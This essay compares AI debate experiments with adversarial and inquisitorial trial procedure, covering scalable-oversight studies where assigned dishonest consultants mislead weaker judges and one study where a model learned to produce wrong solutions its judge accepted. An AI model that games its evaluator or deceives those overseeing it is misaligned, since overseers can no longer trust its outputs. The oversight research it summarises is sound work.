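# What AI Debate Experiments Suggest About Adversarial Legal Procedure

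## The dispute over adversarial trials and the idea of AI debate

Legal systems divide the work of finding facts in two main ways. In adversarial procedure, the tradition of England and the United States, opposing parties find and present the evidence and a largely passive judge or jury decides. In inquisitorial procedure, the tradition of continental Europe, a neutral official directs the investigation and the questioning. In both, the judge or jury who decides what happened is called the factfinder. Lawyers have argued for well over a century about which procedure gets the facts right more often. They have relied mostly on experience and intuition, because the correct answer in a real case is seldom known.

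Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) are studying a related question about how a person can rely on an answer from a system that knows more than the person does. One proposal is to have two systems argue against each other before a human judge. Since 2022 researchers have tested this arrangement on questions whose answers they already know, so they can check whether the judge was right, which courts can almost never do. The experiments share a central feature with adversarial trials, in that two advocates address someone who cannot check the facts alone. How much lawyers can learn from the results depends on what else the two settings have in common.

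### One case in two courtrooms

Suppose a driver hits and kills a pedestrian at a junction, and the state charges the driver with manslaughter. The case depends largely on whether the light was red. A shopkeeper saw the collision from across the street, and a passenger was in the car.

In an adversarial system, the prosecution and the defence each look for evidence that supports their own account. The defence lawyer interviews the passenger before the trial and goes over the testimony. In court, the prosecutor calls the shopkeeper and asks narrow, precise questions. The defence lawyer then cross-examines, trying to show that the shopkeeper is unreliable or to draw out something that helps the driver. When the passenger testifies, the defence lawyer asks questions first and the prosecutor cross-examines. The jurors start out knowing nothing about the case. The judge may also ask questions,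 but Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, points out that too much intervention can lead a higher court to reverse the judgment, and that a judge with no prior knowledge of the case will struggle to ask anything useful.

In the inquisitorial version, a state agency gathers the evidence and puts summaries of what each witness knows into a file called the dossier. The judge reads it before the trial, because questioning a witness well requires some idea of the case. The shopkeeper and the passenger are both the court's witnesses, and a lawyer who coached either of them would come close to committing an offence. The judge first asks the shopkeeper to tell the story freely, then asks questions, including some about credibility. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer may add questions afterwards, but most of the information is out by then. They argue their sides at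 the end, and the defence speaks last.

These are models, and Damaska, a law professor writing in 1975, knew of many exceptions. Germany's code had allowed the parties to cross-examine witnesses since 1877, though in practice nobody did. Spain and the Scandinavian countries also let the parties examine witnesses. He also thought the style of questioning was a fairly small part of the contrast. Who collects the evidence and who decides which facts are in dispute matter far more. If the driver's lawyer and the prosecutor agreed to leave the car's speed out of the case, an American jury would never consider it, but an inquisitorial court would still have to look into it if it bore on the charge.

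### Do partisans reveal the facts or hide them?

The best-known American defence of the adversarial trial comes from the 1958 report of a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the national association of law schools. *Lon L. Fuller and the 1969 ABA Code of Professional Responsibility* (Ariens, 2023) credits most of the conference's work to Lon Fuller, a professor at Harvard Law School. The report became something close to the profession's official view; the bar association's 1969 code of conduct cited it more than twenty times, more than any other source. Fuller's main argument was that a factfinder would settle on a theory too early unless two sides kept the question open.

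Monroe Freedman, a scholar of legal ethics, defends the thesis in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998) that the best way to find the truth is to make a skilled advocate for each side responsible for investigating and presenting the facts from a partisan point of view. In the driver's case, the prosecutor has good reason to find the shopkeeper, and the defence lawyer has good reason to find the passenger and to discover that the shopkeeper had left their glasses at home. Neither lawyer has to be fair-minded, because a relevant fact usually helps somebody, and that person's lawyer will look for it.

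Freedman wants trials to be accurate, but he also values the adversarial system because it gives the accused an advocate who owes nothing to the state, which he regards as a matter of human dignity. Someone who agrees with him could accept a somewhat less accurate procedure to preserve that protection. Experiments that score answers as right or wrong can't settle whether the protection is worth the loss of accuracy.

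The critics start from the same partisan lawyer but expect worse results. Jerome Frank, a federal judge, complained about the poor state of fact gathering in trial courts. *Courts on trial* (Frank, 1949) includes a chapter setting the "fight theory" of trials against the "truth theory", which Bankowski (1981), in *The value of truth*, calls a "slashing attack" on adversarial methods. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, took up Frank's positions a generation later. *The Search for Truth* (Frankel, 1975) argues that American courts leave most of the investigation to paid partisans and wait passively for whatever the parties bring, almost never knowing what the parties have held back. If the passenger privately tells the defence lawyer that the light was red, the lawyer can leave the passenger off the witness list. Frankel concedes that cross-examination exposes liars, but says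 the same techniques make honest witnesses look shifty. The shopkeeper may be right about the light and still look unreliable when questioned about the glasses.

Both camps assume that advocates want to win, but they disagree about whether the opposing advocate can repair the damage this causes. A defender of the system would answer that the prosecutor ought to have found the passenger too. But Damaska points out that sometimes both parties prefer to keep a fact out of court, and then neither has a reason to bring it in.

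Neither side had much evidence. Frankel says his general claims rest on introspection, observation, reading and conversations with other judges. Freedman attributes the profession's faith in Fuller's thesis to intuition and practical experience. He cites some psychological experiments in support of partisan investigation, but does not think they prove that the adversarial system is better at finding the truth.

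### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Developers commonly train AI systems on human judgments. A person compares or rates the system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards outputs that earn high ratings. This method needs a person who can tell a good output from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how this becomes harder for people as tasks get more difficult. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. On still harder questions, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so a rating may reward whatever looks right.

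The three researchers, then at OpenAI, suggested having a second AI system search for flaws. Since an alleged flaw may be false, the first system gets to respond, and the exchange continues until a person can see who is right. In the basic game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks as the sole winner the agent who gave the most true and useful information. In the researchers' example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this one line of argument without having to consider every possible destination.

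All this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that it is easier to refute a lie than to get away with one. If that holds, an agent trained to win should learn to be honest, because a capable opponent would catch its lies. Freedman's trust in the opposing lawyer depends on a similar premise. Irving and colleagues regard their claim as an empirical one that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

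"AI Safety via Debate" offers a theoretical reason for hope, borrowed from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Let *H* be a judge with limited time and *q* a question. (Technically, *H* runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) Working alone, the judge can compute *H*(*q*), which covers the class of problems called P. With one adviser who supplies a piece of evidence *x*, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) holds", the class NP. Adding an opponent changes the form to "there is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) holds", so the first speaker wins only with a claim that survives every possible rebuttal. If the two speakers keep alternating for a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the question's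 length, perfect play before the same limited judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge could do this. Suppose one debater gives a false count of the primes below a billion. The judge cannot count them, but the opponent can demand separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and the opponent points to it. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after about thirty halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

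Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies. The proof assumes perfect players and a judge who makes no mistakes, and the prime-counting game works because the question can be divided cleanly into smaller ones. A question about the colour of a traffic light two years ago can't be divided that way, because a factfinder has to weigh one person's memory against another's. The researchers expected human judges to find it difficult to assess arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence.

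"AI Safety via Debate" reports one formal experiment, which used images instead of language. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. When shown six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two players saw the whole image, and one had to defend the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing six pixels in total, and the classifier then chose whichever of the two digits fitted better. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers tried every possible false digit and counted the image as a loss if any of them succeeded. With four pixels, the classifier was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest player won 85.2% of the debates. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels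 and 59.7% with four.

The players could choose misleading pixels but could not forge them, so the experiment tested the selection of evidence. A trial has no guarantee that the evidence is genuine, because a witness can be mistaken or lie. The researchers also played an informal game in which human debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found lying extremely difficult, but left a proper test to others.

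### Choosing a side and having to defend one

Irving and colleagues compared debate to law, where lawyers and expert witnesses explain technical matters to judges and jurors who have no training in them. They thought that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would help them design debates. They also stressed that debate differs from law because nobody in their game has to defend a falsehood. Each agent picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. The driver's lawyer cannot switch to the prosecution's side, even if the passenger confirms that the light was red.

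Frankel remarked that we are unlikely ever to know how well the adversary technique would work if the contestants were aiming for truth. A debate in which the agents freely choose their sides comes closer to that condition than a trial does, but the agents still play to win, so they have a motive to be honest only as far as honesty persuades the judge.

Most later experiments assigned the debaters sides instead of letting them choose. The 2018 paper already contains the reasons. Human debaters tend to tell the truth if allowed to, so an experimenter who wants to know whether lies succeed has to assign someone to lie. And if the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and an agent trained to play well should come to adopt it. Assigning sides also has a practical benefit, because when both debaters defend the same answer, their argument does little to show whether the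 judge can tell a true case from a false one.

The collision can serve as a small example of such an experiment. An experimenter has a twenty-page account of the accident, which clearly shows that the light was red. That is the ground truth, the independently known correct answer against which the experimenter scores the verdict. The judge, a person or an AI model, must choose between "red" and "green" without reading the account, but the debaters can read it. Their extra information stands in for the superior ability of a future AI system. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The experimenter can then vary what the judge hears.

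| Protocol | What the judge hears before answering |
|---|---|
| Direct baseline | No argument, only the question and the possible answers |
| Consultancy | One consultant arguing for a single answer, which is wrong half of the time by design |
| Dual consultancy | An advocate for each answer, with no replies between them |
| Debate | Two debaters arguing for opposite answers and replying to each other |
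| Open consultancy and open debate | The same as consultancy or debate, except that the consultant or debater chooses which answer to defend |

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of questions that the judge gets right. If a judge believes every consultant, the judge's accuracy will be 50%, no better than a coin toss. Some experimenters also measure calibration, which is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated judge reports 80% confidence, about 80% of those answers are right.

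Assigning sides to the debaters makes the experiments more like litigation. Frankel observes that when two sides in a lawsuit flatly contradict each other about a fact, one is usually right and the other wrong. But in the experiments, which debater must defend the falsehood is typically random, whereas prosecutors choose whom to charge, and Frankel took it as a fact that most criminal defendants who come to trial did substantially what the charge alleges. The debaters have also usually read the same text, while each party in a lawsuit may hold evidence that the other has never seen.

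### Borrowing from law, and arguing back to it

Comparisons between the two fields have mostly carried lessons from law to AI. Besides the 2018 proposal, one example is a suggestion from within AI safety that debate designers study the law of evidence. American federal courts admit relevant evidence by default, with many exceptions that guard against known weaknesses of factfinders. A judge may exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Other rules restrict the use of out-of-court statements and the use of a person's character to show that they acted in keeping with it. Developers could train AI debaters to avoid such arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees them. However, rules shaped by disputes over guilt and liability may work poorly for other questions.

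In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) proposes borrowing from law on a larger scale, using legal reasoning and legal data to teach AI systems what people want. He distinguishes this agenda from two older lines of work, applying law to AI and using AI to improve legal practice and carry out policy. None of the three focuses on what experiments with AI debaters imply about trial design.

Few writers have argued from the debate experiments to the courts, so anyone drawing that inference has to build it largely from scratch. If judges answer more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, it does not follow that two lawyers serve a court better than an investigating judge would. The consultant, unlike an investigating judge, has to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it is true.

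## What a second advocate adds

An opposing advocate can help a factfinder by presenting the other side's case, including whatever the first advocate left out, and by answering the first advocate, showing that a claim is false or that a quotation means something else. Defenders of the adversarial trial usually credit it with both benefits. Trials provide the two together, so courtroom experience can't show how much each contributes, but experimenters can provide one without the other.

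### Short debates over a story the judge could read

Early experiments with short written debates found no benefit from either. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to debate questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a tempting wrong one, using at most 500 characters and one to three excerpts from the text. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and it was five times larger for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend.

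The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story before choosing between the two answers. They saw only the story in one condition, the story and excerpts in another, and the story, excerpts and arguments in a third. About half of the questions had wrong answers that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions. The excerpts helped, and adding the arguments brought no further gain. Of the 91 workers who later answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

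The two writers had not seen each other's arguments, and the researchers suspected that a debate needs replies. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore paid writers to rebut the existing arguments. The 16 judges, the better half of a trial group, had up to five minutes for each judgment. Under the basic payment scheme, judges who read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before they saw the counter-arguments and 72.2% afterwards. Without any arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. None of these differences was statistically significant. The writers had followed their instructions. In a sample, 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the other side.

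This is weaker evidence against opposing advocates than it may seem. Both experiments compared two arguments with none. Neither included judges who heard only one advocate, so neither measured what the second adds. The judges could also look at the story themselves, so an advocate could not hide an awkward passage by leaving it out. If the results carry over to courts at all, they apply more to a trial in which jurors can watch footage of the collision than to one in which jurors depend on testimony from the shopkeeper and the passenger.

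### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge, except for passages that the debaters quoted and the software certified as genuine. The debaters could read the whole story, about 28,000 characters on average. The questions came from QuALITY, and were ones that most readers had got wrong when given 45 seconds with the text but every unhurried reader had got right. Because the stories were fiction, judges had little to go on beforehand, and in 91% of the sessions they started with probabilities between 45% and 55%.

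Nineteen people served as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. In a debate, both debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, then took turns with the judge. Each debater had 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of them for quotation. The judge could ask questions and demand evidence, and gave a probability for each answer after every round. In a consultancy, the consultant had twice the space, so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

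The judge decided when to stop, and received a score for the final probabilities:

*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. Before the deduction for length, a judge who is certain of the correct answer scores 0, an undecided judge scores −1, and a judge who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.3. Because confident mistakes are penalized so heavily, judges get the best average score by reporting what they believe. The second term gives them a reason to stop once more argument is unlikely to change their minds. At 90% confidence, another round is worth the deduction if it adds about two percentage points. The researchers ranked the judges by average score but paid them by the hour.

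Between February and August 2023, the team collected 413 sessions in which either people or OpenAI's GPT-4 argued before human judges.

| Who argued, and how | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
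| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

With human advocates, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two protocols were equally good). They were also better calibrated in debate, where their final confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 17 in consultancy. Ambiguous or faulty questions limited even a perfect judge to an estimated 92.5% accuracy, so debate came fairly close to the maximum.

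In consultancy, judges working with a human consultant were right about three-quarters of the time, but they scored poorly because the scoring penalized long sessions and confident mistakes. They averaged −1.24 after four rounds, worse than the −1 they would have scored by giving each answer 50% at the start and ending the session.

With GPT-4, the researchers detected no difference between debate and consultancy. As a consultant, GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, so an opponent had less to correct. Judges still chose correctly 87% of the time in those sessions, whereas human consultants defending wrong answers deceived them in 40% of sessions. GPT-4 also quoted little and often repeated itself. Newer models argue better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate and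 found that human judges became more accurate after debate but not after consultancy.

The ten-point gap is less certain than it would be if it came from a properly randomised experiment. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy only in June 2023, after participants had practised debate for months, and the group of participants changed during the study. Some stories and questions were also repeated, so the sessions were not fully independent. When the researchers accounted for differences between individual judges, the gap remained statistically significant, but only barely (p = 0.0487). With samples of this size, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about twenty points.

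### How judges went wrong

The researchers reviewed every human session that ended in a wrong verdict, roughly 25 debates and 25 consultancies, and labelled each with one or more causes. In 52% of the failed consultancies, or about 13 sessions, the judge had been unable to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The researchers did not report this failure for debates, where an opponent could present the evidence without waiting for the judge to ask.

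Judges in consultancies tried to find evidence the consultant had left out. In feedback meetings, participants recommended asking for the text around a quotation, requesting passages from parts of the story the consultant had avoided, and confronting the consultant with a rival account of the plot. Dishonest consultants learned to answer that the story contained no such evidence, and to seem as helpful as possible.

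One question concerned "The Cool War", in which a Soviet spy called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans in Stockholm. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted the Cubans as scapegoats, which was the correct answer, or wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. A consultant defending the wrong answer quoted Pashkov's remark to the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge suspected that evidence was missing and asked what someone on the other side would use. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' later arrest but said the scapegoat theory was hard to argue convincingly, and never quoted the passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. After eleven rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

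In a debate on the same question, the judge also favoured the wrong answer after the opening statements, by 70% to 30%. Over the next two rounds, the honest debater quoted the invoice and pointed out that Pashkov planted it after the sale. The judge finished at 99% for the correct answer. The researchers picked these transcripts because they were instructive, so they show how an omission can mislead a judge, but not how often it does.

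This experiment gives the most direct support for the legal claim that an opponent exposes omissions, and Michael and colleagues compare the missing evidence in consultancies to a trial that neglects one side. But both debaters had read the whole story, so the honest one always had access to whatever the other left out. In the driver's case, the defence lawyer may know that the passenger saw a red light while the prosecutor does not know there was a passenger. The experiment suggests that judges benefit when an informed opponent brings out an omitted fact, but it did not test whether a real opponent would discover that fact.

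The error analysis also helps explain an odd result in the table. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, and their judges saw more of it in total (5.8% against 3.5%) but learned much less. The researchers measured learning in bits, where one bit is what a judge gains by moving from 50% confidence in the correct answer to certainty. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round from human debates and only 0.01 from human consultancies.

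Michael and colleagues offer trust as part of the explanation. A judge has little reason to believe a lone consultant's unsupported claim, so the consultant has to keep producing quotations. In a debate, a claim gains credibility when an opponent who knows the story fails to refute it, so the debaters can quote less. The team did not test this hypothesis separately. Another part of the explanation is how the measure works. A judge who moves towards the wrong answer loses bits, and a dishonest consultant can cause this with entirely genuine quotations. The average for consultancy therefore combines real gains from honest consultants with heavy losses to dishonest ones. By the same reasoning, the amount of authentic evidence one party presents in court would be a poor guide to how well informed the factfinder is.

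In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed, even though the debaters were experienced and had the text in front of them. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made. Freedman's defence of adversarial trials depends on each side having a skilled advocate. These failures show why that skill matters, since an opponent who overlooks the decisive passage leaves the judge little better off than a consultant would.

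A quarter of the failed debates ended after a single round, compared with 8% of the failed consultancies. This appears to conflict with Fuller's argument that two opposing sides keep a factfinder from settling on a theory too early. However, the judges had a reason to hurry because they lost points for each round, and jurors cannot end a trial after the opening speeches. The percentages also cover only the failures, so without knowing how often judges stopped after one round and were right, one can't say that stopping early caused the mistakes.

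### Hearing both sides and hearing them reply

In the debate about Pashkov, the later rounds brought both new evidence and an answer to the opponent, and either could have changed the judge's mind. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) came closer to separating the two in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained small AI models to argue about QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, and tested four arrangements on 433 questions.

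With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. The researchers then ran two separate consultancies on each question, one for each answer, and combined the judge's two assessments. Accuracy rose to 72%, although the judge never saw the two cases together. When the judge read both cases side by side, which the researchers call "double consultancy", accuracy reached 75%. A full debate, in which each side could answer the other, raised it to 77%, adding two of the nine percentage points gained over a single consultant.

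Even the last two points may not come from the replies. The researchers trained the debaters against an opponent and the consultants without one, so the debaters may have learned to make better cases. The judge also did as well after one-turn debates, which contain no replies, as after two-turn debates. The researchers note that the teams of Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton found much the same when they compared shorter and longer debates in 2024.

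Arnesen and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The debaters may not have meaningfully refuted each other, or the judge may not have used their refutations. One sample transcript fits the first explanation. In their second speeches, each debater accuses the other of misinterpreting a quotation, then mostly returns to its own case. Replies may also matter more on hard questions. An early version of the debating model would itself have chosen the wrong answer on a third of the questions. On those, judge accuracy was 65.7% with debate and 62.0% with double consultancy. On the rest, the two were nearly equal, at 82.5% and 82.2%.

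In litigation, this supports the simpler argument for a second advocate, which is that a factfinder who hears both the driver's evidence and the prosecution's can see which is stronger, even if neither lawyer mentions the other's. But the result comes from small models and a model judge. With people, the error analysis by Michael and colleagues suggests that replies have some value. A lack of engagement between the debaters contributed to 21% of the failed debates and to none of the failed consultancies, where there was nobody to engage with. Nobody in that experiment heard both sides without replies, so there is no figure to compare with the 75% and 77%.

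### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a more recent experiment, gives the second speaker a different job. An AI model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, then decided whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, an open consultancy, the proposer argued without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. The judge could see each problem and proposed solution in full, so neither speaker could withhold evidence, and the critic could help only by noticing an error.

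The researchers tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. They scored the judges from 0 to 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. The critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points on three pairings, though on one of these the gain halved to about 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. On the other two pairings, the critic made no detectable difference. Most of the improvement came from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same benefit.

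In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges in these pairings who reached the right verdict after a debate had nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In one unsuccessful pairing, the share of correct verdicts that rested on such a check fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate. Once a critic had spoken, the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough. Five pairings is also a small sample.

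When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and left only the opening positions, the successful judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time with no measurable loss of accuracy, so practically all of the benefit came from one independent critique.

This critic differs from opposing counsel because it disagreed only when it judged the solution to be wrong, so its disagreement was itself evidence for the judge. A defence lawyer contests the prosecution's case whether or not the driver ran the light, so a juror can learn only from the content of the objection, not from the fact that the lawyer objects. The second condition also looks harder to meet in court. A judge can test a program against the critic's counterexample, but a juror who hears that the shopkeeper had no glasses on can compare this with the other testimony and cannot rerun the collision. If the finding extends to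 trials, it suggests that an opponent will help least where the factfinder treats the lawyers' disagreement as one more piece of testimony.

### What replies may prevent

An experiment that removes the replies and compares verdicts could understate the value of replies, because advocates who expect an answer may argue differently from the start. Michael and colleagues suggest this as one reason their debates succeeded where the earlier ones had failed. Their debaters never knew which round would be the last, so a lie always risked exposure. The writers in the two-turn experiment knew nobody would answer their counter-arguments.

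Some evidence for this kind of effect comes from training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without an opponent, the model increasingly learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. A critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this. With an even weaker judge, the exploitation set in faster, but adding another round to the debate compensated. The extra round helped in a setting where the advocates had many thousands of chances to learn what the judge would accept.

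Trial lawyers also learn from experience what persuades a jury. By analogy, the prospect of a reply might keep a lawyer from making a claim that the other side could easily refute. The trial transcript would not show this effect, because it would contain neither the claim nor a rebuttal. This is a conjecture about courts, since nobody measured the effect in lawyers in these experiments, and lawyers form their habits under professional rules and reputations that the models do not have.

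### Cross-examination

The finding that rebuttals don't add much has little bearing on the value of cross-examination. Debaters in these experiments exchange written speeches addressed to a judge, and the closest equivalent at trial is the exchange of closing arguments. In cross-examination, a lawyer questions a witness, who has to answer. The evidence in a QuALITY debate is a fixed text, so a debater can dispute what a passage means but has no witness to question.

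The closest these experiments come to the questioning of a witness is a judge questioning a dishonest consultant, and that judge knew almost nothing about the story. Damaska's warning about judges who come to a case unprepared applies here. The judge in the Pashkov consultancy asked for the opposing evidence, the opening lines and the closing lines, and still missed the invoice. A cross-examiner who had read the story would have asked about the stolen car. An informed opponent would probably question a consultant better than the judge did, but none of these experiments gave an opponent that task. A direct test would have someone who has read the story question the consultant in front of the judge, and would compare the verdicts with those reached when the same person gives a speech instead.

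Such a test would also have to check whether hostile questioning makes honest witnesses seem unreliable, as Frankel feared. The written debates show a mild form of this harm. Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer, because the honest debater had misread part of the story or the dishonest debater had persuaded them that the honest one was lying.

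## Whether better advocacy helps the true side

Suppose the driver's family pays for an excellent defence lawyer, who finds the passenger, prepares the testimony and builds the cross-examination around the shopkeeper's missing glasses. This work may prevent a wrongful conviction if the light was green, or free a guilty driver if it was red. Critics of adversarial procedure complain that verdicts depend on who has the better lawyer, or who can afford one. Frankel's worry about honest witnesses under cross-examination leads to the same complaint. In criminal cases the richer party is usually the state. Keith Findley, a law professor who helped found the Wisconsin Innocence Project, argued in *Adversarial Inquisitions* (2011) that few defendants can match the police investigators and crime laboratories available to a prosecutor.

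Defenders such as Freedman can reply that two able lawyers should find more evidence and catch more mistakes than two poor ones. This should help the true account, since there is usually more genuine evidence for it.

Critics and defenders of adversarial procedure can both be right, because the defenders are thinking of both lawyers improving together and the critics are thinking of one lawyer outclassing the other. AI researchers can set each advocate's skill separately, which no court can do, but they have mostly studied what happens when both advocates improve.

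### Making debaters more persuasive

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment. Language models argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Debates ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech, and software marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

The researchers needed debaters of many strengths, so they gave four models varying amounts of help with their speeches. In best-of-N selection, a debater drafts N versions of a speech, and a second model that has not seen the story picks the most convincing one. In critique and refinement, a model that has seen the story writes several criticisms of a draft, and the debater revises the draft in response to the most helpful one. A lawyer might do something similar by rehearsing before a mock jury or a colleague. Neither method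 uses the correct answer, so both push the debater towards whatever is persuasive.

Twenty debaters then met in a tournament. Each pair argued every question twice, swapping sides, so that nobody profited from drawing the easier answer. From the results the researchers calculated Elo ratings, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. If one debater's rating exceeds the other's by *d* points, its predicted chance of winning is

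*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Across three model judges, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had a rating of 141 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rating of −60 when each chose from 16 drafts. Under the rating formula, that 201-point difference gives GPT-4 Turbo about a 76% chance of beating GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A high rating means only that judges often side with a debater, which could reflect sound argument or successful deceit. To tell these apart, Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. The models were more persuasive when defending correct answers, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge chose correctly more often when the debater had a higher rating.

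With the strongest debaters, judges did much better than they could alone:

| Judge | Direct baseline | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed well over half of the gap for the model judge that couldn't. The human result is also stronger than in the earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues, where debate had no detectable advantage when GPT-4 was the advocate.

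Human judges were less accurate when they heard two weaker debaters, but the comparison is rough because these debates used different questions. In 67% of the debates that human judges decided wrongly, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. Better advocacy for the true answer could have prevented some of these errors.

### The opposite result with a single advocate

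Greater persuasiveness had the opposite effect in consultancy. When Khan and colleagues let consultants choose from more drafts, the judge became less accurate because consultants with the wrong answer improved more than those with the right one. The researchers suggest that the models' honesty training had already made them good at defending the truth but bad at defending falsehoods, so the dishonest consultants had more room to improve.

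That training is a reason to be cautious about the debates too. Models told to defend a wrong answer sometimes conceded, even when their instructions forbade it. A trial lawyer is unlikely to do this, so the debates may overstate how much easier it is to argue for the truth. But reluctance to lie can't easily explain why the honest side's advantage grew with skill. If selection simply helped the models overcome that reluctance, the advantage should have shrunk in debate, as it did in consultancy.

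Verified quotations also mattered. Judge accuracy fell when the researchers removed the quotations and left only the arguments, and rose when they removed the arguments and left only the quotations. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker ones invented more, so much of a strong debater's skill lay in finding genuine passages. The defenders' reply is therefore better supported where skill consists of finding evidence that the factfinder can trust than where it consists of explaining evidence away.

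A broader test gave a weaker result. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) rated five debaters on hidden-text questions and on others, such as mathematics and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. All five did better when arguing for the correct answer. On the hidden-text questions, this advantage was slightly larger for stronger debaters, and judges were somewhat more accurate when the debaters were stronger. Neither trend was clear on the other questions. Choosing the best of four drafts made a debater more persuasive without making the judge detectably more accurate. The ratings came from debates with only opening statements, so they could not reflect skill at rebuttal.

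### What advocates learn from trying to win

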